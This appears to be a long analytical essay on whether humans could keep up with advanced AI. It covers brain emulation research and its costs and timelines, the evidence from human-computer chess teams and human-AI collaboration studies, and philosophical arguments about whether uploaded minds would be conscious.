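Sceptics often bring up the worm because scientists have had its connectome since 1986 and still can't emulate it. Schons replies that the animal is unusually hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and no software can follow all the shapes its body makes. Researchers have recorded about half the neurons in worms held still and less than a third in worms that move freely. He thinks a zebrafish larva is a more likely first success. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, still considers a small worm the most scientifically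 grounded starting point.

A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain under an electron microscope. This gives the fish an advantage, because most datasets combine the activity of one animal with the wiring of another, so researchers can't directly check how a particular neuron's connections produce its behaviour. When Schons wrote, the team was still proofreading the scan and expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

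Work on the fruit fly has moved fastest. In 2024 a group at Berkeley published a model built on the fly's complete brain connectome. When they fed sugar signals to its digital taste neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain stayed inactive, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

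In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems linked that model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that more than 125,000 neurons produced several behaviours, and the company's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that it had uploaded a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, disagreed in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. A random signal sent to such a body could also produce movement that looks like a fly walking.

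*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this criticism. The researchers used a connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so signals could travel from the senses to the neurons that drive the legs. Their model has 172,433 neurons and keeps the 2024 model's settings without tuning. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls and reached 95 percent of them. When the researchers gave each neuron the same number of connections but different partners, the flies reached only 18 percent. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2 percent. Much of the flies' success clearly depended on their particular wiring, though a fixed rule still turned the activity of the leg neurons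 into steps.

In this experiment, only seven of 15 pathways with a known role in real flies passed every test. A neuron called the giant fibre, for example, triggers a fly's escape jump, partly through a direct electrical link to the neuron that works the jump muscle. The connectome doesn't show such links, and the signal died out until Minnick and colleagues added one by hand. Smells also set off 68 percent of the cells in the simulated fly's main learning centre, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly, until the researchers cut one class of connection to 15 percent of its strength. After that correction, the simulated fly could learn to avoid a particular odour. Another group seems to have run into similar limits in *The cyborg fly* (2026), a preprint subtitled "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins".

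Researchers have modelled only separate regions of the mouse brain, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The largest human model is much bigger but much less realistic. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of real speed. The team inferred the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation showed that computers can handle a network of that size, but not whether they can run a human mind, because the wiring was mostly guesswork.

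### The falling price of a connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, published a report on what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, imaging the brain would cost $200 to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Proofreading was so expensive because tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two together, and people have to search the images for these errors. Proofreading one mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more. At that rate, 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million people one year.

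Three advances have since brought the estimate down. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER uses a learned model of neuron shapes to reject implausible joins, which cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. The non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins so that each lights up in its own colour, making them easier to follow. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies to swell tissue to as much as 20 times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can show connections that used to require an electron microscope.

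Schons first says these methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later in his essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions, and each further one in the tens of millions. The higher figure for the first connectome looks more realistic, because an eightyfold cut would still leave Wellcome's proofreading cost at about $90 million to $260 million, and imaging would add to that.

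Schons multiplies by 1,000 for a human brain, which gives about $100 billion for the first connectome at today's prices. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives a much lower figure. The user who posted it, djbinder, did many of the calculations with Anthropic's Claude and thinks a human scan might cost about $4 billion if someone combined the best tissue-swelling method with faster microscopes that already exist. Nobody has yet made that combination work at the necessary resolution. Even if it does work, it will produce only a map of the brain, which can't learn by itself.

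### An emulation that cannot form memories

Suppose technicians copy a woman's brain perfectly as it was at one moment, but the connections in the model can never change. She wakes up in the computer, remembers her wedding and still speaks French. Someone tells her that the upload worked, and she is delighted, but a few minutes later she has forgotten the conversation. The last day she remembers will always be the day before the scan, so she can't get to know a new friend, keep a promise or change her mind for long.

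Such an emulation would not preserve a person in the sense that matters to people who hope to upload. They want psychological continuity, an unbroken chain of memories, intentions and character linking a person to their later self. The uploaded person's chain would end at the scan, because nothing that happened afterwards could add to it. People with severe amnesia are still people. But even Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, got better at new physical skills with practice, which a frozen emulation couldn't do.

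Most of today's models are frozen in this way. djbinder explains why learning is much harder to model than thinking from one second to the next. Neurons pass on signals within milliseconds, by rules that scientists have tested for decades. Connections strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones grow over days and weeks, through chemical processes that scientists understand much less well. To see a single connection clearly, researchers have to preserve and destroy the tissue, so they can't look at the same one again a week later. They could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and examine them at different times. Nobody knows how many such measurements they would need, but a million might cost about $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5 to $10 billion.

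Small errors in these rules might change a person a great deal. Lack of sleep and drugs such as benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, can impair memory without destroying any connections. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might sound like the right person on its first day and then gradually change, as someone might after years on an unsuitable drug. djbinder warns that the technicians could end up with someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

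A scan might not capture a person's memories. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70 percent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but they didn't agree on which physical details matter. The median respondent gave a roughly 40 percent chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to create a successful emulation.

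The first human emulation may not be of anyone in particular. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains because no single brain will supply enough, and says the result will be generic. A generic emulation might be very useful for testing drugs, but it would not transfer any person into a computer.

### When it might arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made an early attempt to estimate when a human brain might be emulated. He simulated 100,000 possible futures, randomly varying the level of detail an emulation needs, a project's budget, the growth of computing power, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take, all within ranges he thought plausible. In each future, emulation arrived once the last requirement was met. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 50 percent chance that it will do so before 2064. The middle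 half of the dates runs from 2053 to 2080, and only 2.4 percent fall before 2040.

Sandberg says the results mostly reflect his own guesses. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the futures he modeled, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues now think experimental data is the bottleneck. The bottleneck affects how much warning people would get. If it is computing power, emulations of small animals will work for years before a human one does. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress.

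Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly, could take another three to eight years. If that works, his optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early. His budget for the human emulation is less than the $100 billion he estimates the first human connectome would cost at today's prices, so it depends on prices falling much further. The neuroscientists in the 2025 survey gave much later median dates of about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

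Even Schons's optimistic date for emulating a generic brain is only just before 2050, the late end of the forecasts for superhuman AI. Based on the published forecasts, an upload of a particular person is very unlikely to come before superhuman AI. But the emulation forecasts are mostly about what human researchers will do, and superhuman AI could do much of the research for them.

### The steps AI can't hurry

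djbinder's memo asks how long emulation would take if advanced AI arrived tomorrow and set to work on it. Tracing neurons through the images would become almost free, and AI could design much better experiments. The steps that remain are physical, and each depends on the one before it.

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding how neurons compute and learn | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature |
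| Testing the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | At least one whole brain to scan, emulate and compare with a living mouse's behaviour |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Weeks of chemical preparation, then imaging |

The shortest times add up to 7 months and the longest to 20. The memo gives about 6 months as the very optimistic total and more than 12 as realistic. No one would want to skip the mouse, because scanning destroys the brain. If the team later found that it had missed an important molecule, it couldn't go back and look.

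More money could shorten the scan, but only by buying an enormous amount of equipment. djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. A three-month scan would take about four times as many of both, and there aren't nearly that many suitable microscopes in the world. AI could run the factories to make them, but somebody would have to build those factories or convert existing ones.

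The weakest point in the estimate is that a superintelligent AI might find a better method altogether. djbinder doubts this, because a brain's wiring holds petabytes of information unique to one person, spread through more than a litre of tissue in details a few millionths of a centimetre across or smaller. MRI is far too coarse to pick this up from outside, and light scatters before it gets deep enough. This is a good argument against noninvasive scans of living people, but it is less convincing about the total time, since it assumes that AI couldn't design much faster ways to prepare and photograph dead tissue. djbinder admits to not having tried hard to work out what a superintelligence might invent.

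Schons is sceptical for a different reason. Emulation involves dozens of steps in sequence, any of which can fail, so greatly speeding up some of them may not make the whole process much faster. He also thinks neuroscience depends on skills that people learn through years of lab work. AI-controlled robots might learn these faster, but they would also have to practise on real tissue.

If djbinder is about right, superhuman AI would arrive before uploading and bring it forward by decades. On the fastest AI forecasts, the first uploads could come around 2030, long before any date in the forecasts that assume no help from superhuman AI. A year or two between superhuman AI and the first uploads would matter little if people could still direct what AI does, but a great deal if they had permanently lost that ability.

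### Should anyone fund it?

Some people who worry about AI have hoped that emulation would be a safer route to powerful minds, because a copy of a kind and sensible person would start out with human values. Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhanced humans for much the same reason. Copies of trusted people could also watch over AI systems during a dangerous period. Schons began his research hoping that copying human thought and behaviour into AI would align it better with our values, but he is less certain now because AI is developing so fast.

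djbinder rejects most of this case. Researchers can inspect and test the inside of a language model far more thoroughly than a person's mind, and even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Running costs are a further problem. Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The memo's strongest case for funding is a world in which governments have halted AI development and emulations have time to mature. djbinder puts the chance that emulations are useful in principle at 10 percent, and the chance that governments then agree on a halt at another 10 percent. With these and other rough guesses, $100 million spent on emulation now would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million.

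Others think the research could do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that no project can reach a true human emulation without first producing partial results that make AI more powerful. AI companies could then use the project's findings about how brains reason and learn, years before any trustworthy emulation existed. The danger is greatest if researchers fill the gaps in their data with machine learning. They could train the missing parts until the model performed well, but most ways of performing well aren't human, so the model might become less like a person as it became more capable.

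This argument is hard to test, since neuroscience has recently given AI companies little they could use. djbinder estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. This estimate is reassuring if the future resembles the past, but the post's claim is about discoveries nobody has made yet.

A commenter on the post, who works on AI alignment, agrees with it about full-emulation projects but defends mapping connectomes. He thinks the cortex runs one large learning method, which would be dangerous to copy, while our innate drives depend on a few thousand separate groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. Scientists work out about ten of these groups a year. A connectome would help them find the ones that matter most, perhaps including those behind compassion, and so might show how to build an AI that cares about people. The post's author isn't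 sure that connectomics alone would be harmful, but distrusts the reasoning, because AI researchers have often accepted a little acceleration in return for safety benefits and misjudged the trade-off.

Success would also be dangerous, because it could give one person more power than any ruler has had. An uploaded person could copy themselves and alter their own mind far more easily than anyone with a living brain, and might have no equals to keep them in check. On djbinder's figures this wouldn't happen at once, because early emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed and would depend on whoever owned the data centre, though cheaper chips could change that.

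There are good reasons to fund emulations of flies and fish apart from uploading, including better drugs and a better understanding of the brain. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so modest sums could make a large difference to the field. They are unlikely to make uploading arrive before advanced AI, though. djbinder estimates that even if advanced AI is ten years away, all the field's work until then would shorten the wait for uploading afterwards by about two months.

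## Would a human joined to an AI outperform the AI alone?

Even if merging with AI becomes possible in time, merged people would still have to match AI systems that work alone. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks they couldn't, and he argues in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) that humans and AI won't merge by default.

People have never merged with their tools, he says, even when they could. A surgeon could implant a sword in someone's arm, but it would be a terrible idea. Merging with AI would take much more than an interface. Someone with a calculator in her head could think "add 7 + 5" and get the answer, but that isn't much better than holding one. To go further, engineers would have to rewire every part of her brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still hers.

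Finally, Alexander argues that the human part would soon make the combination worse than the AI alone. He says that for about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period in other fields to be over before anyone can merge with AI. A few eccentric rich people might merge later, but they would only be "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

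The point about tools is the weakest. An implanted sword is a bad idea mainly because its owner can't put it down or swap it for a better one, and a tool can be closely involved in someone's thinking without being inside her body, as Otto's notebook is. The calculator is a better example, because a faster link doesn't help much when the person's own thinking limits the speed. But a supporter of merger could accept both points and hope for a deeper joining. The chess argument also counts against that hope, because it concerns what the human contributes, however close the link.

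### What happened in chess

Kasparov began testing human-computer teams in 1998, with a match in Spain in which both players could consult a chess program. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any kind of help, including other people. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two American amateurs won the first big one. They were rated 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event, and ran several chess programs on three computers. Their advantage was presumably skill at running the programs rather than at chess.

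The computer chess expert Kenneth Regan later measured how well such teams played in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to check the moves from all eight tournaments in that series, held between 2005 and 2008, and from a similar number of performances by computers alone. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, 85 came from freestyle events. But when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the teams came out slightly behind the computers. Error size is arguably the fairer measure, since a move can differ from Stockfish's and be almost as good. So the teams may have had only a modest lead even in their best years.

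The economist Tyler Cowen praised human-computer chess teams in his book *Average Is Over*, but by November 2013 he was having doubts. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) describes a forum discussion in which some players thought humans no longer helped in ninety-minute games but still helped in correspondence chess, which allows about a day for each move. In games of thirty or sixty seconds, humans had added nothing for some time.

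The best direct comparison comes from a tournament held a few months later. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), written by the tournament's director, reports the score after 18 of the 29 rounds. Human-engine teams had played 96 games against engines playing alone, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. Twenty of the wins came with the white pieces, and Nickel concluded that the teams' advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening, which people could prepare beforehand. People also helped by comparing engines that disagreed and choosing between moves that an engine rated equally, but they took up time and made mistakes operating the software. One private engine on powerful hardware scored evenly against the teams, with 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses.

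By 2017 the advantage had almost gone. *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum thread about a freestyle event held that spring, quotes Patrik Schoupal, who was in fourth place when Nickel wrote. He says that no human can suggest anything the engines don't already see, and that he may stop playing because "the joy is out". Another player in the thread still thinks teams are better than engines, but calls the gap negligible. The final placings don't settle whether teams are better, because accounts differ on whether an engine or a team came first, and the third-placed player complains in the thread that only a tie-break kept him from finishing higher.

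Human partners therefore seem to have helped engines in long games until at least 2014, but very little by 2017. That is closer to twenty years than to Alexander's ten, though the evidence is thin. It consists of one director's interim score and the opinions of hobbyists, not a controlled match between an engine and the same engine with a human partner. Later results in correspondence chess look even worse for humans, but all the players had engines, so the results don't compare a team with an engine alone. An anonymous poster in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, says that the world championship begun in 2022 produced 126 draws and no wins. But chess is probably a draw if both sides play well, so a slightly better player has no way to show it.

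In a comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern drew a general lesson from all this. He says that human-AI teams led for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in the board game Go, after which the human was a liability. A commenter objected that nobody can generalise from games with fixed rules and no hidden information to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from chess when the lesson was comforting. That is a fair complaint about them, but answering the objection would take evidence from other kinds of work.

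### Teams in other kinds of work

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI, whichever did better alone.

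Teams did worst on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (a loss of 0.27). They gained 0.19 when creating something, such as text or images, but there were so few comparisons that the gain could be due to chance. Results varied most with whether the human or the AI was better alone. Teams beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

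In one set of experiments, people saw an AI's prediction before answering, and the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the team 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

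Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using 420 papers, and found much the same result. Teams did 0.53 better than humans alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out the most unusual ones shrinks the loss to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks on their work. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than today's. The result therefore probably overstates how much humans add.

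These findings support both parts of Alexander's prediction. People who work with AI outperform people who don't, which gives each person a reason to use it, but they don't perform as well as the AI alone.

### When to overrule the machine

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time, and a woman may overrule it. The answers she leaves alone are the same as they would have been without her. The pair therefore does better than the AI only if, in the cases she overrules, she is right more often than the AI is:

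pair's accuracy = AI's accuracy + share overruled × (her accuracy in those cases − AI's accuracy in those cases)

A human can improve on an AI's answers without being better than it in general, but she has to know where it is likely to be wrong. Even if she is good at this, and overrules 60 percent of its mistakes and only 4 percent of its correct answers, she can make the results worse. If the AI gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, she fixes 30 of its 50 mistakes but spoils 38 of its correct answers. Together they get 94.2 percent right, slightly less than the AI's 95 percent alone.

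The table shows the same woman with three different AIs, again over 1,000 questions.

| AI alone | Mistakes she fixes | Correct answers she spoils | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 162 | 29 | 86.3% |
| 95% | 30 | 38 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 6 | 40 | 95.6% |

She greatly helps the first AI but hinders the other two, even though her judgement is equally good in each row. She stops helping when the AI's accuracy passes about 94 percent. Even this overstates her usefulness, because a better AI's remaining mistakes are usually harder to spot. Cowen noticed the same thing in chess, where people had to look deeper and deeper to find serious disagreements among the best programs.

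An implant wouldn't fix this. It might let her overrule the AI faster, but she would still have to know when.

She and the AI could instead divide the work in advance, so that each does the parts they are better at and neither overrules the other. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work did better, both against humans alone and against the better of the human and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this may reflect other differences between the experiments. Neither review included tasks that a human or an AI could do only with the other's help, and teams might do best on those. But dividing the work only helps while there are parts the human does better, and superhuman AI would by definition leave very few.

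### Goals and better brains

Supporters of merger can reply that humans contribute more than skill. In all these experiments the researchers had already decided what counted as a good result, but outside the laboratory somebody has to decide that. An AI may be better than any doctor at predicting how many months a harsh treatment would add to a patient's life, but the patient should decide whether the extra months are worth it. If she refuses because she would rather be at home, she hasn't made an error that an accuracy score could detect. Some decisions also need a human's approval to be legitimate. A prisoner might reasonably object to a sentence that no human had approved, even if the AI was fairer than most judges. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation.

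This reply is right about why people should stay in charge, but it doesn't give them much reason to merge, because the patient can say what she wants out loud. Picking one goal out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, roughly a second of human output at the rate Zheng and Meister measured. Checking that the AI pursued her goal is much harder and again takes skill. Legitimacy also lasts only as long as courts, voters and customers insist on a human, and they may stop insisting as society comes to rely on AI.

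A second reply is that the human part doesn't have to stay the same. Chess engines improved every year, while the brains of the people who played alongside them didn't. A brain that engineers could upgrade, or an upload running on the same kind of chips as the AI, might improve as fast as the AI, and then the human part would never have to hold it back.

The chess record and the experiments don't count against this reply, because nobody has ever tested a partner who could be upgraded. But the upgrades would have to be fast and continual, and on djbinder's estimates of speed and cost, early uploads would start a long way behind. Alexander's remark about rewiring every part of the brain is also a problem for this reply. The human part falls behind if it stays as it is, and the more engineers change it to keep up, the less clear it becomes that it is still the human part. Premise 2 of the case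 for merger therefore looks false for brains like ours once AI is clearly better at the work. It can be true for rebuilt brains, but only at some risk to premise 3, that the person survives.

### When the human part slows the whole

Competition makes this worse, because the human part reduces speed as well as accuracy. Suppose a merged trader's AI half makes 1,000 decisions an hour, and she needs half a minute to consider each one. She can check at most 120 an hour, or 12 percent. If a faster AI half makes 100,000 decisions an hour, she can check about one in a thousand. If she insisted on approving every trade, her rivals' AI systems would make hundreds of trades while she considered one.

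Freestyle players faced a mild form of this problem. Nickel observed that engines playing alone saved time on their opening moves and used all of their opponents' thinking time to analyse the position. According to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, many players wanted longer games, mainly because humans might then have a better chance to contribute. Tournament organisers could agree to that, but nobody can give the slower side more time in a market or a war.

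The human part of a merged mind could give up its role voluntarily. On the figures in the table, a trader whose AI half is right 99 percent of the time makes more money if she never overrules it. She might choose to give up her veto over small trades, then over larger ones as the profits came in, and each step would be sensible. In the end she would still be connected to the system and still own the profits, but she would have no effect on its trades. Companies that sell the AI half would encourage this, since a version that asked for approval less often would earn its users more. *The Silent Consensus* describes owners removing human managers for much the same reason, though here the manager is part of the merged mind.

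The pressure could go further for uploads, because software can be edited. Moravec's patient turns down his own capacity for boredom once his mind is running on a machine. If two copies of an uploaded engineer compete for work, and one of them no longer gets bored or misses her children, employers will probably prefer that one. After many rounds of this, the successful copies might retain little of the person they came from.

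An owner rich enough not to care about losing money could keep her veto, and a law could require human approval for certain decisions. Ordinary chess protects its players with a similar rule. Engines beat every grandmaster, but human tournaments still thrive because engine help counts as cheating. Freestyle chess, which allowed engines, was by 2017 a hobby for a few hundred people worldwide, by one player's estimate in *$20,000 ICUC*. The ban works in chess because engines outside a tournament can't take anything from the people in it. A country that kept human approval in its factories or its army would fall behind any rival that didn't, unless they all agreed to the same rule. If they could agree on that, they could probably also agree to limit AI directly, and then people wouldn't need to merge with it to keep up.

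## Would a brain rebuilt in a computer still be conscious?

Even if engineers succeeded in uploading people, and the uploads talked, joked and grieved just as the originals did, they might feel nothing. A person is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be her. For example, coffee has a taste for her, and a headache hurts. A machine might complain of a headache without feeling any pain. If merger turned us into machines like that, the leading minds in the world would behave like humans and have records of human childhoods, but none of them would enjoy anything.

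People who hadn't merged couldn't settle the matter by asking an uploaded mind whether it was conscious. Kurzweil predicts that machine minds will "get mad if others don't accept their claims" to be conscious. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, replies that convincing claims can be false, as those of subprime lenders were. The danger also begins well before full uploading. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* points out that if microchips can't support consciousness, replacing even one part of the brain with them could diminish a person's conscious life.

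Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and interact, not on what they are made of. Anyone who accepts it has little reason to think that silicon itself would prevent consciousness. The best-known opponent of this view is the philosopher John Searle. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book that told him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones people passed in. To a Chinese speaker outside, the room would seem to understand the language, but Searle wouldn't understand a word. He thought that a computer running a program also follows rules without understanding.

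### One neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to break this stand-off in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He argues that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation, in enough detail, has exactly the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's state depends on the others and on signals from outside, but leaves out what the parts are made of. The description has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably enough for a brain.

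To test the principle, he assumes that it is false. There could then be a robot with silicon chips in place of neurons that has the same organisation as Chalmers and feels nothing. He builds a series of cases between himself and the robot:

1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that takes in the same signals and sends out the same signals, so the rest of the brain carries on as before.
2. They replace the neuron next to it, connect the two chips directly, and continue until no neurons are left.
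3. At every stage the patient says and does exactly what he would have said and done anyway.
4. He was conscious at the start and, by assumption, isn't at the end. So his experience either vanished all at once or faded along the way.

If the patient's visual experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have caused the loss. The surgeons could then turn the whole visual field on and off by swapping that neuron in and out. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. Small causes can have large effects elsewhere in nature, but slightly smaller causes then have intermediate effects, which would not happen here.

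If experience faded, someone partway through the change would have only faint experiences. Chalmers calls this person Joe. Joe is at a basketball game with a headache. He exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, though he sees only a tepid pink, and complains about his head, though he feels only a twinge. He isn't lying, because he makes the same judgements as anyone else would, but he is wrong about nearly everything he feels even though his reasoning works perfectly. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but unlike Joe's, their judgement is damaged.

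Chalmers thinks both outcomes are much less plausible than a third, in which the patient's experience never changes and the robot is conscious. He offers this as a reason to believe the principle, not as a proof.

### A switch between two circuits

The case of Joe suggests that a silicon copy of you would feel something, but its experiences might differ from yours. Suppose your copy sees blue where you see red. Ten unnoticeable steps couldn't lead from red to blue, so the series of cases between you and the copy must include two that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences.

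Now surgeons install the silicon version of that tenth in your head, beside the living tissue, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of your brain. You look at an apple and someone flips the switch. The apple should turn from red to blue, or at least to some other colour, and back again at the next flip. Chalmers calls these shifting experiences dancing qualia. But the rest of your brain receives the same signals in both positions, so you don't react or say that anything odd is happening. You could be staring at the apple and not notice the change. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe. He adds that if experience could change in this way, ours might be changing all the time, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same job.

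Somebody could in principle carry out this experiment, but Chalmers sees no point, because the volunteer would certainly report that nothing had changed. This is also the argument's weakness, because the set-up guarantees that report whatever the volunteer feels.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that an unnoticed change in experience would not be absurd. Introspection, the ability to observe one's own experience, is something the brain does. If the front of the brain gets exactly the same signals as before, introspection might well miss a real difference. Chalmers assumes that a rational person who pays attention will notice a large change in experience. This is true of ordinary people, as far as anyone can tell, but all the evidence comes from brains whose parts have not been replaced.

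The argument still commits sceptics to the view that someone can think perfectly clearly, pay close attention, and have no idea what she is feeling. Many people will find that harder to believe than the idea that silicon can feel.

### Losing experience without being able to say so

Searle described gradual replacement differently. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, your experience shrinks as the chips go in, and you notice it happening. A doctor holds up a red object and asks what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually you have no experience at all, though your body carries on.

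This is more frightening than Joe's case but less likely. Chalmers objects that nothing in the brain could account for the horror. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done if all were well, and during a basketball game they would normally support thoughts about basketball. If the same activity in the same neurons now amounted to panic, thoughts would no longer depend on the brain at all. Searle believed that thoughts do depend on the brain, so the objection seems to succeed against him.

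Agar's version avoids this problem. He compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient with an electronic assistant that supplies every name she forgets. The patient probably knows about the assistant. Someone with brain chips wouldn't know she was losing her mind, because people usually discover this by failing at things, and she would never fail. She would lose her mind gradually, without any terror. Her case is like Joe's, so anyone who can accept Joe's case doesn't need Searle's more dramatic story.

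### What a real chip would copy

The argument so far assumes that chips can do exactly what neurons do. Chalmers accepts that if silicon couldn't match a neuron's behaviour, no silicon system would share our organisation and his principle wouldn't apply. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar materials to have the organisation that consciousness requires. So a person could accept the whole argument and still doubt that any computer will ever be conscious.

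Susan Schneider (2016) says it is probably a mistake to assume that brain chips will match neurons exactly, since they may be faster, or poor copies. Small mismatches probably wouldn't end consciousness, because people stay conscious despite losing neurons and consuming caffeine and alcohol.

Merging with AI would require large changes, though, because a brain like ours would slow an AI down unless engineers kept rebuilding it. A rebuilt mind no longer has its original organisation. Chalmers's principle implies that a faithful copy would be conscious at first, but not that it would stay conscious after the upgrades. Schneider suggests that a superintelligent system might eliminate consciousness because consciousness is too slow and inefficient. People do many things best without thinking about them, such as driving a familiar road. If experience takes up time, the competition that would favour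 uploads that don't get bored might also favour uploads that have no experience at all.

Agar worries that thinking a million times faster might leave no thought long enough to be felt, because the brain's fast processes, such as working out where a tennis ball will land, are unconscious, and its conscious ones are slow. But the tennis calculation is fast compared with the rest of the same brain. If every part of an upload sped up together, each thought would last as long as before relative to the others. Chalmers points out that engineers could slow such a system down to our speed and run the switch experiment on it. If the slowed version is conscious, it would be strange if the same steps produced no feeling just because they ran faster.

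### Wired like a brain, or alive like one

Some scientists think that a system's organisation isn't enough to make it conscious. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to the physical connections among a system's parts. In this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another more than they would if the system were split into separate pieces. Each transistor in an ordinary computer chip connects to only a few others, so supporters of the theory think the chip has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. On their view, an exact emulation of your brain on such a chip would talk like you but feel little or nothing, while a machine with artificial neurons physically wired together like real ones could be as conscious as you are.

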